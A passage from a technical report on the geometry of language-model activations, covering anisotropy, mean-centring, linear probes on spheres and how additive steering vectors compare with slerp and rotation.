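One early explanation for anisotropy was that the loss function keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction during training, which could shift all the activations. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, using models that read single characters or bytes and so have few rare tokens or none. These models were also anisotropic, and those that used only characters or bytes seemed to be more so. In speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image transformers were anisotropic in some layers, but MiT was not.

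Godey and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause. An attention block computes how strongly one token attends to another from the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If all the queries share a large component and all the keys share a similar one, the dot products become larger and the block can concentrate on a few tokens. Across checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated.

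In reply, Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) showed that the large Pythia models are isotropic, and that training had adjusted their final LayerNorm in a way that produces isotropy. This refutes the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic. It matters less for probes and steering vectors, because researchers usually apply those in the middle layers, well before the final LayerNorm.

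Self-attention doesn't seem to be necessary for anisotropy either. Mamba, an architecture without it, carries information forward in a running state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as quantum mechanics and pizza, and found an average cosine of 0.9999. Ethayarajh's results had suggested that models are less anisotropic if their tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. But when *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) allowed this in a small Llama model, the cosines went up. I therefore see anisotropy as a strong tendency with several possible causes.

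Researchers also debate whether the extreme coordinates are dispensable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they are, but *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the models rebuilt the extreme coordinate inside it.

### How close together activations are in current models

Holmström and colleagues measured the average cosine of random pairs in 21 models from five families. At the layer where each model mixed its languages most, the average ranged from 0.86 (an angle of about 31 degrees) in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 (about 8 degrees) in several models, including Qwen3-8B. Anisotropy didn't seem to hurt performance, since the two most anisotropic families, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

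In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found lower cosines in three models that generate both text and images. They compared single text tokens at the middle layers, leaving out the first token of each sentence. The average cosine was 0.75 in UniAR (about 41 degrees), 0.51 in Liquid (about 59 degrees) and 0.36 in Emu3.5 (about 69 degrees).

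Results vary between papers partly because the papers compare different things. Many researchers average the activations over a whole sentence before comparing them, which preserves the shared mean but partly cancels the individual parts. In the example above, the average of nine unrelated activations has a shared part of 8 and an individual part of 6/√9 = 2, so two such averages have a cosine of 0.94 instead of 0.64. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves more generally that longer texts look more alike by this measure, whatever they are about.

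The numbers 8 and 6, whose ratio is 0.75, are fairly realistic. Adler and colleagues averaged the activations of each of the most frequent tokens in Gemma-2-2B and measured how far these averages lay from the overall mean. In the deeper layers, the typical distance was 0.6 to 0.75 times the length of the mean. In GPT-2, the ratio was about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and fell to 0.3 at the last layer. If the individual parts are at right angles, the GPT-2 ratios imply cosines of 0.61 and 0.92 between the averages of two tokens. Single activations must be somewhat further apart, because averaging a token's activations removes the differences between its contexts.

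Similar prompts produce activations that are closer still. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared the last-token activations for 169 demographic groups and found a median pairwise cosine of 0.90, or 26 degrees, and a minimum of 0.73. Steering researchers often build their vectors from prompts that differ in only a word or two, so the angles between their activations may be at the small end of this range.

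### How much longer the arc is than the chord

On a sphere of radius 1, as on the globe, two points separated by an angle θ (in radians) have a chord of 2 sin(θ/2) and an arc of θ. A larger radius lengthens both in the same proportion, so for two activations of any common norm

arc / chord = θ / (2 sin(θ/2))

For small angles this is approximately 1 + θ²/24, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the error. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula for curved surfaces, which gives the same approximation for a sphere.

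| Angle | Cosine | Arc divided by chord | Depth of the chord's midpoint below the surface, as a share of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.01 | 3% |
| 50° | 0.64 | 1.03 | 9% |
| 70° | 0.34 | 1.07 | 18% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.11 | 29% |
| 120° | −0.50 | 1.21 | 50% |
| 180° | −1.00 | 1.57 | 100% |

Anisotropy puts typical activations closer together, so the sphere's curvature matters less in practice. The average cosines in current models range from 0.36 to 0.99, which correspond to angles of 69 and 8 degrees. The arc is 6% longer than the chord at 69 degrees and less than 0.1% longer at 8 degrees. In the example with lengths 8 and 6, even two activations on opposite sides of the parallel are only 74 degrees apart, and the arc is 7% longer. If activations were spread evenly, typical pairs would be 90 degrees apart, and the arc would be 11% longer.

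This small error doesn't change which activations are nearest to each other, because the arc and the chord both grow with the angle. The chord's midpoint is a bigger problem, because when two activations are 70 degrees apart, it lies 18% below the surface, which is more than norms ordinarily vary within a layer. The average of many unrelated activations lies even deeper. In the example, this average is the shared mean, which has length 8 on a sphere of radius 10.

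### What subtracting the mean repairs

With a large shared mean, cosines cover only a narrow range. If c is the cosine between the individual parts of two activations in the example, the cosine between the activations themselves is

0.64 + 0.36c

Unrelated activations have a cosine of 0.64, and activations whose individual parts point in opposite directions still have a cosine of 0.28. Treating any cosine above 0.6 as a sign of similar meaning would classify nearly all activations as similar. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) calls this the galaxy-far-away effect, because the stars of a distant galaxy all lie in almost the same direction from Earth.

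Centring, which means subtracting the mean from every activation, leaves only the individual parts, so the cosine becomes c. When Zeng and colleagues rescaled activations to length 1 and centred them, the average cosine between text tokens fell from 0.75 to 0.17 in UniAR, from 0.51 to 0.09 in Liquid and from 0.36 to 0.15 in Emu3.5. The averages stayed above zero, probably because the team subtracted the midpoint between the text and image means.

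Activations can have an average cosine of zero after centring and still be unevenly spread. For example, the average would be about zero if half of them pointed in one direction and half in the opposite direction. IsoScore, a measure used in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), avoids this problem by measuring how evenly activations are spread across the available dimensions, regardless of where their mean is.

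By that standard some models remain very uneven. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions accounted for 98% of the variance around the mean. Linear probes trained to recognise the language of a text did no better than chance using only those two directions, but were right 96% to 99% of the time using all the others.

Centring can also remove useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* tested how well distances between activations matched differences between demographic groups in survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.19 to 0.30. But the task depended on pairs of the same type, and centring lowered the correlation among these for all three types tested.

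### Centred activations and the sphere

Centring moves the origin from the centre of the sphere to the tip of the mean vector. The activations still lie on the same sphere, but they are no longer all the same distance from the origin. For an activation of norm 10 at an angle φ to a mean of length 8, the distance after centring is

√(164 − 160 cos φ)

In the example, every activation is at 37 degrees to the mean and has a centred norm of 6. If the angles instead ranged from 32 to 41 degrees, the centred norms would range from about 5.3 to 6.6, even though every original norm was still 10. Centring activations to get meaningful cosines can therefore remove the constant norm that justified the spherical picture.

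The choice of origin also affects thresholds for the concept score. Suppose the shared mean contributes 2 to every activation's component along a concept direction, and the individual part adds 1 if the text expresses the concept and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. If every activation has a norm of 10, texts that express the concept score 0.3 and the others score 0.1. A threshold of zero would count every text as expressing the concept, while a threshold of 0.2 would separate the two groups.

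Some steering methods use a threshold of zero. For example, *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) rotates a token's activation only if its component along the trait direction is negative. If the shared mean has a large positive component in that direction, the method could leave every activation unchanged, even for tokens that show unusually little of the trait.

Rotating an activation about the origin rotates the shared mean it contains as well as its individual part. Suppose we rotate the activation from the example by 30 degrees towards a concept direction at right angles to both parts. It gains a component of 5 in the concept direction and keeps its norm of 10, but its shared part shrinks from 8 to 6.9 and its individual part from 6 to 5.2. On the globe, it moves from 53 degrees north to about 44, away from the parallel where all the other activations lie.

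We could keep the shared part at 8 by turning only the individual part. With the same norm and the same component of 5 along the concept, the rest of the individual part would shrink to √(100 − 64 − 25), or about 3.3. This preserves what all activations have in common but reduces what is specific to the text.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this trade-off by finding the steered activation that reaches a chosen concept score while changing other features as little as possible. If all directions matter equally, the best solution is slerp, which moves the activation along the great circle towards the concept direction. Otherwise, the method weights each direction by the average squared component of ordinary activations along it.

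The method computes these weights without centring the activations. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the weight along the mean is 64. If the individual parts are spread evenly over the other 4,095 directions, each of those directions has a weight of 36/4,095, or about 0.009. The method would therefore preserve the shared mean and lose more of the individual parts. With centred activations, the weight along the mean would be zero, so the method would not protect it. Which choice is better depends on how much the later layers rely on the shared mean, which can't be determined from the geometry alone.

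### Why a difference of means escapes the shared part

A steering vector made by difference of means avoids much of this trouble. If μ is the shared mean, and p and n are the average individual parts of the positive and negative examples, then

v = (μ + p) − (μ + n) = p − n

The shared mean μ cancels out of the concept direction v, however long μ is. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a linear probe can also absorb a shift of all the activations by changing its offset b. The cosine between an activation and v has no offset to adjust. Since μ and v need not be at right angles, μ can still raise or lower every concept score.

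The cancellation works only if the shared part is the same in both sets of examples. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for negation in four languages. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, a single extreme coordinate accounted for 84% to 93% of each vector's squared length. Its value must have differed between the negated and positive sentences, or it would have cancelled. In the Qwen and Llama models, no coordinate accounted for more than 4%.

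This coordinate made the vectors for different languages look almost identical, with an average cosine of about 0.96 in both Gemma models. When the researchers set it to zero, the average fell to 0.64 in the smaller model and 0.67 in the larger one. But the share of translations in which the vector added or removed a negation changed by only about half a percentage point on average, so the vectors could steer without the extreme coordinate. The test doesn't show exactly what that coordinate contributed, because the researchers had rescaled each vector to its original length, which made the other coordinates roughly three times as large.

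## Can a linear probe separate classes on a sphere?

A linear probe can separate most of the classes that researchers look for, even if every activation lies exactly on a sphere. Its flat boundary cuts off a round region of the surface, and for two ordinary clusters this is the best possible boundary. The probe fails on some shapes, such as a band around the middle of the sphere, but it would also fail on those shapes in flat space. In experiments on real models, probes trained only on the directions of activations are about as accurate as probes trained on the raw activations.

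### A flat boundary cuts off a cap

Let u be an activation divided by its norm. A probe with weights w and offset b outputs "yes" when w·u + b is positive. Since u has length 1, w·u is ‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and u, so the condition becomes

cos(w, u) > −b / ‖w‖

The probe compares the activation's direction with the direction of w and applies a threshold to the cosine. The directions that pass form a spherical cap, which *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) defines in the same way. If w points to the North Pole of a globe and the threshold is 0.87, the cap is everything above 60 degrees north. If the threshold is zero, the cap is a hemisphere. With suitable w and b, a probe can cut off a cap of any size around any point.

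The gains in RMSNorm don't change this, although they stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. A weight of 3 on a coordinate with a gain of 2 has the same effect as a weight of 6 on that coordinate before the gain. A flat cut through the ellipsoid is therefore equivalent to a flat cut through the sphere with rescaled weights.

On raw activations, the threshold depends on the norm:

cos(w, h) > −b / (‖w‖ ‖h‖)

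In an example from the previous section, every activation had a norm of 10, texts that expressed a concept had a concept score of 0.3, and other texts had 0.1. With ‖w‖ = 1 and b = −2, the threshold is 0.2, which separates the two groups. If norms ranged from 9 to 11, the threshold would range from 0.22 to 0.18, and the probe would still make no mistakes. But it would miss the concept in an activation with a norm of 5, where the threshold is 0.4, and would classify every activation with a norm of 25 as expressing the concept, because the threshold there is 0.08. So the ordinary variation in norm within a Llama or Qwen layer does little harm in this example, but a first token whose activation has an extremely large norm could cause errors. If b is zero, the norm has no effect on the classification.

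Some probes use cosines explicitly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested one with the score

cos(x, a₊) − cos(x, a₋)

where a₊ and a₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. This may look like a method for curved space, but each cosine is the dot product of u with a fixed vector of length 1, so their difference is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of u. The method is a linear probe on normalised activations that takes its weights from two averages instead of from training.

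Probes that rely on averages can be unreliable when data is scarce. In some experiments, Tyagi and Heimersheim had only a few real spam emails, so they asked a language model to write more. As the share of synthetic emails grew, the cosine probe became much worse at detecting spam, while trained linear probes still improved slightly. They suspect the synthetic emails were too similar to one another and pulled the average away from real spam.

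### The best classifier for two clusters

The standard model of a cluster in flat space is the isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve that spreads equally in every direction. If two classes are isotropic Gaussians with the same spread, no classifier beats a linear one. On a sphere, the counterpart of the isotropic Gaussian is the von Mises-Fisher distribution.

We can derive it from the Gaussian. Take an isotropic Gaussian with standard deviation σ whose centre is at distance m from the origin in the direction μ, and keep only the points that land on the unit sphere. The density at u is proportional to exp(−‖u − mμ‖² / 2σ²), and

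‖u − mμ‖² = ‖u‖² − 2m μ·u + m²

On the unit sphere, ‖u‖² is always 1 and m² is a constant, so only the middle term varies. This leaves

p(u) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·u), with κ = m/σ²

The concentration κ measures how tightly the points cluster around μ. At κ = 0 they spread evenly over the whole sphere. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) gives the constant for d coordinates as

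C(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / ((2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2−1)(κ))

where I is a standard function called the modified Bessel function of the first kind. For our purposes, the important point is that C(κ) doesn't depend on u or μ.

Now suppose two equally common classes follow von Mises-Fisher distributions. The best classifier picks the class with the higher density at u, so it checks whether the following is positive:

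log (p₊(u) / p₋(u)) = (κ₊μ₊ − κ₋μ₋)·u + log C(κ₊) − log C(κ₋)

This is a weighted sum of the coordinates of u plus a constant, which is what a linear probe computes. If one class is more common than the other, only the constant changes. If the classes have the same concentration, the boundary is the great circle halfway between their mean directions.

The boundary is flat even if one class is much more concentrated than the other. In flat space it would be curved, so a linear probe is more useful on the sphere in this case. If a broad cluster surrounds a tight one in flat space, any plane that cuts off the tight cluster also cuts off a large part of the broad one. But if both clusters are centred on the North Pole of a globe, a plane can cut off the tight cluster and leave most of the broad one behind. Algebraically, the boundary between two Gaussians with different spreads is curved by a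 term in ‖x‖², which is constant on a sphere.

*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) used the von Mises-Fisher model to distinguish human-written from AI-written text. In GPT-J-6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the directions in each class had a single peak, and the two classes had similar concentrations. But a von Mises-Fisher distribution spreads equally in every direction around its mean, and real activations often don't, as in the Qwen3-8B layer where two directions hold nearly all the variance.

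A linear classifier can still be the best one when the classes spread unevenly. We can describe uneven spread by adding a term u·Au to the log density, where the matrix A sets the spread in each direction. If the two classes have the same A, these terms cancel in the log density ratio and the best classifier is linear. If A differs between the classes, the best boundary is quadratic, as it is for two Gaussians with different covariances in flat space.

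### Classes that one linear probe cannot separate

Suppose a class consists of every point on a globe within 30 degrees of the Equator, which is half the surface. A linear probe has only one threshold, so it cannot match both edges of this band. If the threshold is at 30 degrees north, the probe correctly excludes the northern cap but includes the southern cap, so it misclassifies a quarter of the surface.

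A class made of two opposite caps causes the same problem. If latitude represented sentiment, with praise in the north and insults in the south, then "strong feeling of either kind" would be such a class. Difference of means would fail completely, because the two caps together have the same average as the band between them, the centre of the globe. A researcher who already had a probe for positive versus negative sentiment could separate the classes with two thresholds on its output. But training a linear probe on strong versus weak feeling wouldn't find that direction, because the strong examples lie equally far out at both ends of it.

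Interleaved arcs are also difficult to separate. If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any run of consecutive months from the rest, so a linear probe can distinguish April to September from October to March. No line can separate the odd-numbered months from the even-numbered ones, and the best line classifies only 7 of the 12 correctly.

These failures are certain only if the activations differ in no dimensions beyond those pictured. In a space with at least 11 dimensions, a hyperplane can divide 12 points in general position into any two groups. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and "March" and "April" probably differ in many ways besides their positions on a circle. A probe could therefore separate odd months from even ones even if the model doesn't represent that distinction in any systematic way.

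Recovering the month itself takes two linear outputs, because a single weighted sum projects the circle onto a line. If θ is 30 degrees times the number of the month, one output can be trained to predict cos θ and the other sin θ. Together these determine the angle. For example, April and August both have a cosine of −0.5, but their sines are 0.87 and −0.87. If each output has an error of about a tenth of the circle's radius, the angle is off by about 6 degrees, and rounding to the nearest month is correct about 99% of the time.

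A linear classifier with twelve outputs, one per month, also works. Each output measures how far an activation lies in the direction of its month, and every point on a circle lies further in its own direction than any other point on the circle does. The same is true of a sphere, so a plane can separate any single point from all the others. No plane can do this for a point in the middle of a flat cloud of points.

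### What a probe loses by measuring the chord

Hai and Li (2026) prove in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that a linear probe's ability to separate two classes on a sphere depends on the straight-line distance between them (the chord), not the distance along the surface (the arc). As the classes move apart along the surface, the chord grows more and more slowly and can never exceed the sphere's diameter.

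Their model places the centres of two classes on a sphere of radius R, separated by an arc of length r. Each activation starts at the centre of its class and takes a random step along the surface, with standard deviation τ in each direction. It then receives noise with standard deviation σ in every direction of the surrounding space, including directions that lead off the sphere. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the steps along the surface are small, the best linear probe has an AUC of approximately

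Φ(c / (√2 σ_w)), where c = 2R sin(r/2R) and σ_w² = σ² + τ² cos²(r/2R)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The formula follows from measuring each activation's position along the chord. The average positions of the two classes differ by the chord's length, c. Positions within each class have standard deviation σ_w, so the difference in position between a random positive and a random negative example has mean c and standard deviation √2 σ_w. The AUC is the probability that this difference is greater than zero. The cosine appears because the surface slopes away from the chord, so only part of each step along the surface changes the position along the chord.

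On a sphere, c is at most 2R, so the AUC is at most Φ(√2 R/σ_w). In flat space, c is unbounded, so the AUC can get arbitrarily close to 1.

Suppose two classes are 90 degrees apart on a unit sphere, with noise of σ = 0.5 and no steps along the surface. The chord between them is √2, or about 1.41, so the AUC is Φ(1.41/0.71) = Φ(2), or about 0.977. Using the arc length of 1.57 instead would give Φ(2.22), or about 0.987. The table repeats the calculation for other angles.

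| Angle between classes | Chord | Arc | AUC by chord | AUC by arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.921 | 0.931 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1.57 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 2.09 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 3.14 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

With this much noise, the ceiling is 0.998. With noise of σ = 1 it would be 0.921.

Hai and Li checked the formula on artificial data from spheres of known curvature, where they could score each point along the true chord. Across a range of curvatures and distances, the formula was off by 0.004 on average and by 0.013 at most. As the classes moved apart, the AUC levelled off on the spheres but kept rising on a flat surface.

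They then tried to recover the difference with three detectors that aren't limited to flat boundaries: a kernel classifier, a small neural network, and an oracle that knew the sphere and both class centres. The oracle moved each point back to the surface and compared its arc distances to the two centres. In the tests where the arc predicted an AUC at least 0.02 higher than the chord did, the kernel classifier and the neural network did no better than the linear probe. In one test, with the classes 172 degrees apart on a sphere of radius 0.5, the oracle had an AUC of 0.934 and the linear probe 0.933.

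The oracle could hardly have done better. On a sphere, the centre nearest to a point by arc is also the nearest by chord, so both distances give the same classification, and the boundary is a plane. The noise in the worked example is equal in all directions, so the classes are two Gaussians with the same spread. Hai and Li prove that no classifier beats the best linear one in that situation. A cleverer probe therefore could not achieve the AUC of 0.987.

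Hai and Li suggest that a detector could reach the higher figure if the noise moved activations only along the surface, but a linear probe may do equally well in that case. Suppose the activations vary only along the great circle through the two centres. The linear score is then proportional to the sine of the angle from the midpoint. The sine increases throughout the range from −90 to 90 degrees, so ranking activations by linear score or by angle gives the same order and the same AUC. The AUCs can differ only if some activations fall outside this range.

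The ceiling also matters only when there is far more noise than a high-dimensional sphere normally allows. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so noise spread evenly over 4,096 directions has a standard deviation of at most 1/64, or about 0.016, in each direction. The ceiling is then Φ(90), which is indistinguishable from 1, and even two classes 5 degrees apart have an AUC above 0.9999. The ceiling could matter if the variation within each class were concentrated along the direction that separates the classes.

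### Why the tests on real models do not reach the ceiling

Hai and Li also trained probes on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2 to detect which of two groups a sentence mentioned, such as men or women. The probes covered gender, race, religion and age, with 340 pairs of sentences for each attribute. The sentences in each pair differed only in the group mentioned. The AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute.

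The classes were between 8 and 40 standard deviations apart, and a separation of 4 already gives an AUC of 0.998. These results fit either a flat or a curved space, because the probes had no errors for curvature to explain. Hai and Li never estimated σ_w in the language models, so we don't know where the ceiling would be. They also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, and such averages lie inside the sphere even if every activation is on it.

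Rewriting the sentences in more natural language made the task slightly harder. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8 and the AUC fell to 0.984, close to the 0.977 that the flat formula predicts. This match doesn't rule out curvature either, because the researchers calculated the separation from the activations' coordinates, which already reflect the chord.

The probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, for a reason unrelated to geometry, when 70% of the sentences mentioned no group and had random labels. Even an ideal probe could have reached only about 0.755. In 51% of pairs of one positive and one negative example, at least one example mentions a group, and an ideal probe ranks nearly all of those pairs correctly. In the other 49% it can only guess, and being right half the time adds 24.5 percentage points to the AUC.

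Curved boundaries didn't help on the real activations. Across 72 comparisons, the kernel classifier's median AUC was 0.068 lower than the linear probe's, and the neural network's was 0.015 lower. With 300 training and test sentences in total, the more flexible methods seem to have lost more by overfitting than they gained from curvature. In separate experiments, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that a two-layer neural network was negligibly better than a linear probe at the most important layers.

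### Probes on raw and normalised activations

A more direct test of the spherical picture is to put the activations on a sphere before training the probe. Aparin and Gaintseva did this for truthfulness, toxicity and two datasets of film reviews, in the seven models whose norms they had measured. They trained one linear probe on raw activations, one on activations divided by their norms, and one on the norms alone. The table gives accuracies averaged over the four datasets.

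| Model | Raw activation | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |

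The raw probe was more accurate in 13 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the normalised probe was more accurate in 10, and they tied in 5. The largest difference was 0.9 percentage points. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%, where 50% is chance. The curves for raw and normalised activations nearly overlapped across layers.

Gemma-2-9B is the most informative case because its norms vary so much that a raw probe's cosine threshold could change a lot from one text to the next. Normalising the activations removes this variation, but it made the probe only 0.8 points more accurate on truthfulness and slightly less accurate on the other three datasets. The varying norms therefore don't seem to be the reason probes did worse on Gemma than on any other model.

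The experiment rules out the concern, raised at the start of this report, that probes succeed mainly by picking up differences in length. Both kinds of probe have flat boundaries, so the experiment doesn't compare flat boundaries with curved ones. It also covers only three fairly broad concepts.

In an earlier paper, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) found a small advantage for normalisation. They trained probes for truthfulness, humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness on Llama 2 and Mistral models. They rescaled the inputs to length 1 because this "marginally" improved accuracy, both for logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe) and for difference of means. In early experiments, their probes were also marginally more accurate on the output of the normalisation layer than on the residual stream. They tested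 each concept on only 128 examples, so chance could easily change an accuracy of 85% by 3 points.

A small gain could also come from the training procedure rather than the geometry. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, large norms dominated the optimiser's updates, and the probe's accuracy depended more on the activations' scale than on what they encoded. Standardising changes which boundary the optimiser finds, but that boundary is still flat in the original coordinates.

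Scale also matters because training usually penalises large weights. If the activations are 20 times as long, weights a twentieth as large produce the same output, so the same penalty restricts the probe much less. A fair comparison of probes on raw and normalised activations would tune the penalty separately for each.

### Cosines between individual activations

Comparing whole activations by cosine similarity can work much worse than using a linear probe. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, gave three chat models 30 different personas and recorded activations during 15-turn conversations. They then tried to identify the persona behind a new activation, using either a linear probe or the ten training activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.

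| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Ten nearest neighbours by cosine | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| The same, using 10 directions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| The same, using the 10 directions with most variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The cosine's disadvantage has little to do with the sphere, since choosing neighbours by straight-line distance gave AUCs within 0.02 of those for cosine. Norms varied by only about 10% in these layers, so both methods would mostly pick the same neighbours. Subtracting the mean first changed the cosine AUCs by less than 0.005, so the shared mean doesn't explain the disadvantage either.

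Cosine similarity weights every direction equally, even though most of the variation between activations has nothing to do with the persona. A linear probe learns which directions matter. Nearest neighbours became much more reliable when Sun, Lu and colleagues kept only ten directions taken from the probe's weights, but less reliable when they kept the ten directions with the most variance. The linear probe's advantage over cosine fell from about 0.2 to 0.03–0.09 on a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of single sentences.

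## What does adding a steering vector do to an activation on a sphere?

Adding a steering vector turns an activation towards that vector along a great circle and usually makes it longer. The normalisation layer then discards the length, so the next block receives the same input as if the activation had been rotated by the same angle. Additive steering and rotation steering still differ in how much they turn the activation at each token. They also leave activations of different lengths in the residual stream, which matters from the second block after the intervention onwards.

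### Addition followed by normalisation is a rotation

Let h be an activation with norm r, s a concept direction of length 1, and θ the angle between them. We can split h into a part along s and a part at right angles to it:

h = r cos θ · s + r sin θ · v

Here v is a unit vector at right angles to s. Adding α times s changes only the first part:

h + αs = (r cos θ + α) · s + r sin θ · v

The result lies in the same plane as h and s. This plane passes through the centre of the sphere, so it meets the surface in a great circle. If α is positive, dividing the result by its norm gives a point on that circle between h and s. Its angle θ′ to the concept direction satisfies

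tan θ′ = r sin θ / (r cos θ + α)

If s points to the North Pole of a globe, every activation moves due north. This changes its latitude but not its longitude, which stands for everything else about the activation.

Vu and Nguyen derive this result and also apply it to directional ablation, which removes an activation's entire component along s. Ablation corresponds to α = −r cos θ and moves every activation to the Equator. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same rotation for the changes a task instruction makes to an activation, so the geometry isn't specific to steering.

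### Why coefficients do not carry over between layers

When the activation starts at right angles to the concept direction, the formula becomes tan θ′ = r/α. A coefficient of 50 moves an activation of norm 100 from 90 degrees to 63.4, a turn of 26.6 degrees. The same coefficient turns an activation of norm 400 by only 7.1 degrees, and turning it by 26.6 degrees would require a coefficient of 200. Because norms grow with depth, a coefficient that works well in an early layer can have very little effect in a late one.

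Papers also differ in what the coefficient multiplies. In the formula above, s has length 1, so α is the length of the added vector. Yao and colleagues point out that Activation Addition leaves the difference between its two prompts at its original length, while Contrastive Activation Addition rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers. A coefficient of 2 can therefore add vectors of different lengths in the two methods.

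A better unit is the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides by the average norm at the layer, which makes doses comparable between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes further and scales the vector by each token's own norm. If the added vector is ρ times as long as the activation, then

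tan θ′ = sin θ / (cos θ + ρ)

and the norm has dropped out. At ρ = 1 the right-hand side equals tan(θ/2), so adding a vector as long as the activation always turns it exactly halfway to the target. The experiments in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tried values of ρ from 0 to 1, so no additive edit in that range went more than halfway.

### The same turn with slerp

Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation, moves a chosen fraction t of the way along the arc between two directions. For an activation's direction u and a concept direction s at an angle θ, it gives

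slerp(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · u + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · s

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that the result has length 1 and lies at an angle of exactly tθ from u. The two directions must not be opposite, because opposite directions have no unique shortest arc between them. We multiply the resulting direction by the original norm to get an activation, as *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) does in a method for diffusion language models.

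Suppose the activation starts at 90 degrees to the steering direction s and we rotate it 30% of the way there, which is 27 degrees. Slerp gives 0.891u + 0.454s. Dividing both weights by 0.891 gives u + 0.51s, which points in the same direction. Adding a steering vector of length 0.51r therefore changes the activation's direction exactly as this slerp does, but it increases the norm from r to about 1.12r, while slerp keeps it at r.

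For any starting angle, the matching coefficient is

α = r sin(tθ) / sin((1 − t)θ)

Adding a steering vector can shorten an activation. If the activation points away from the concept direction, a steering vector of moderate length reduces the activation's opposing component. For example, when the angle between them is 120 degrees, adding a vector of length 0.5r shortens an activation of length r by 13%.

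### How the dose varies between tokens

Slerp and addition can be set to turn one token's activation by the same angle, but they will then generally turn other tokens' activations by different angles. The table compares three ways of steering that all turn an activation by 27 degrees if it starts at 90 degrees. All the activations have the same norm r, and each cell gives the final angle, with the size of the turn in brackets.

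| Starting angle | Adding 0.51r | Slerp by 30% | Rotating by 27° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20° (10°) | 21° (9°) | 3° (27°) |
| 60° | 41° (19°) | 42° (18°) | 33° (27°) |
| 90° | 63° (27°) | 63° (27°) | 63° (27°) |
| 120° | 89° (31°) | 84° (36°) | 93° (27°) |
| 150° | 125° (25°) | 105° (45°) | 123° (27°) |

When an activation is within 90 degrees of the concept direction, addition and slerp turn it by the same amount to within about a degree. They differ more for activations that point away from the concept. Slerp turns these activations the furthest, while addition turns activations most at around 120 degrees and less beyond that, because more of the added vector goes into shortening the activation. Near the concept direction, rotation by a fixed angle turns an activation almost three times as far as the other two methods do.

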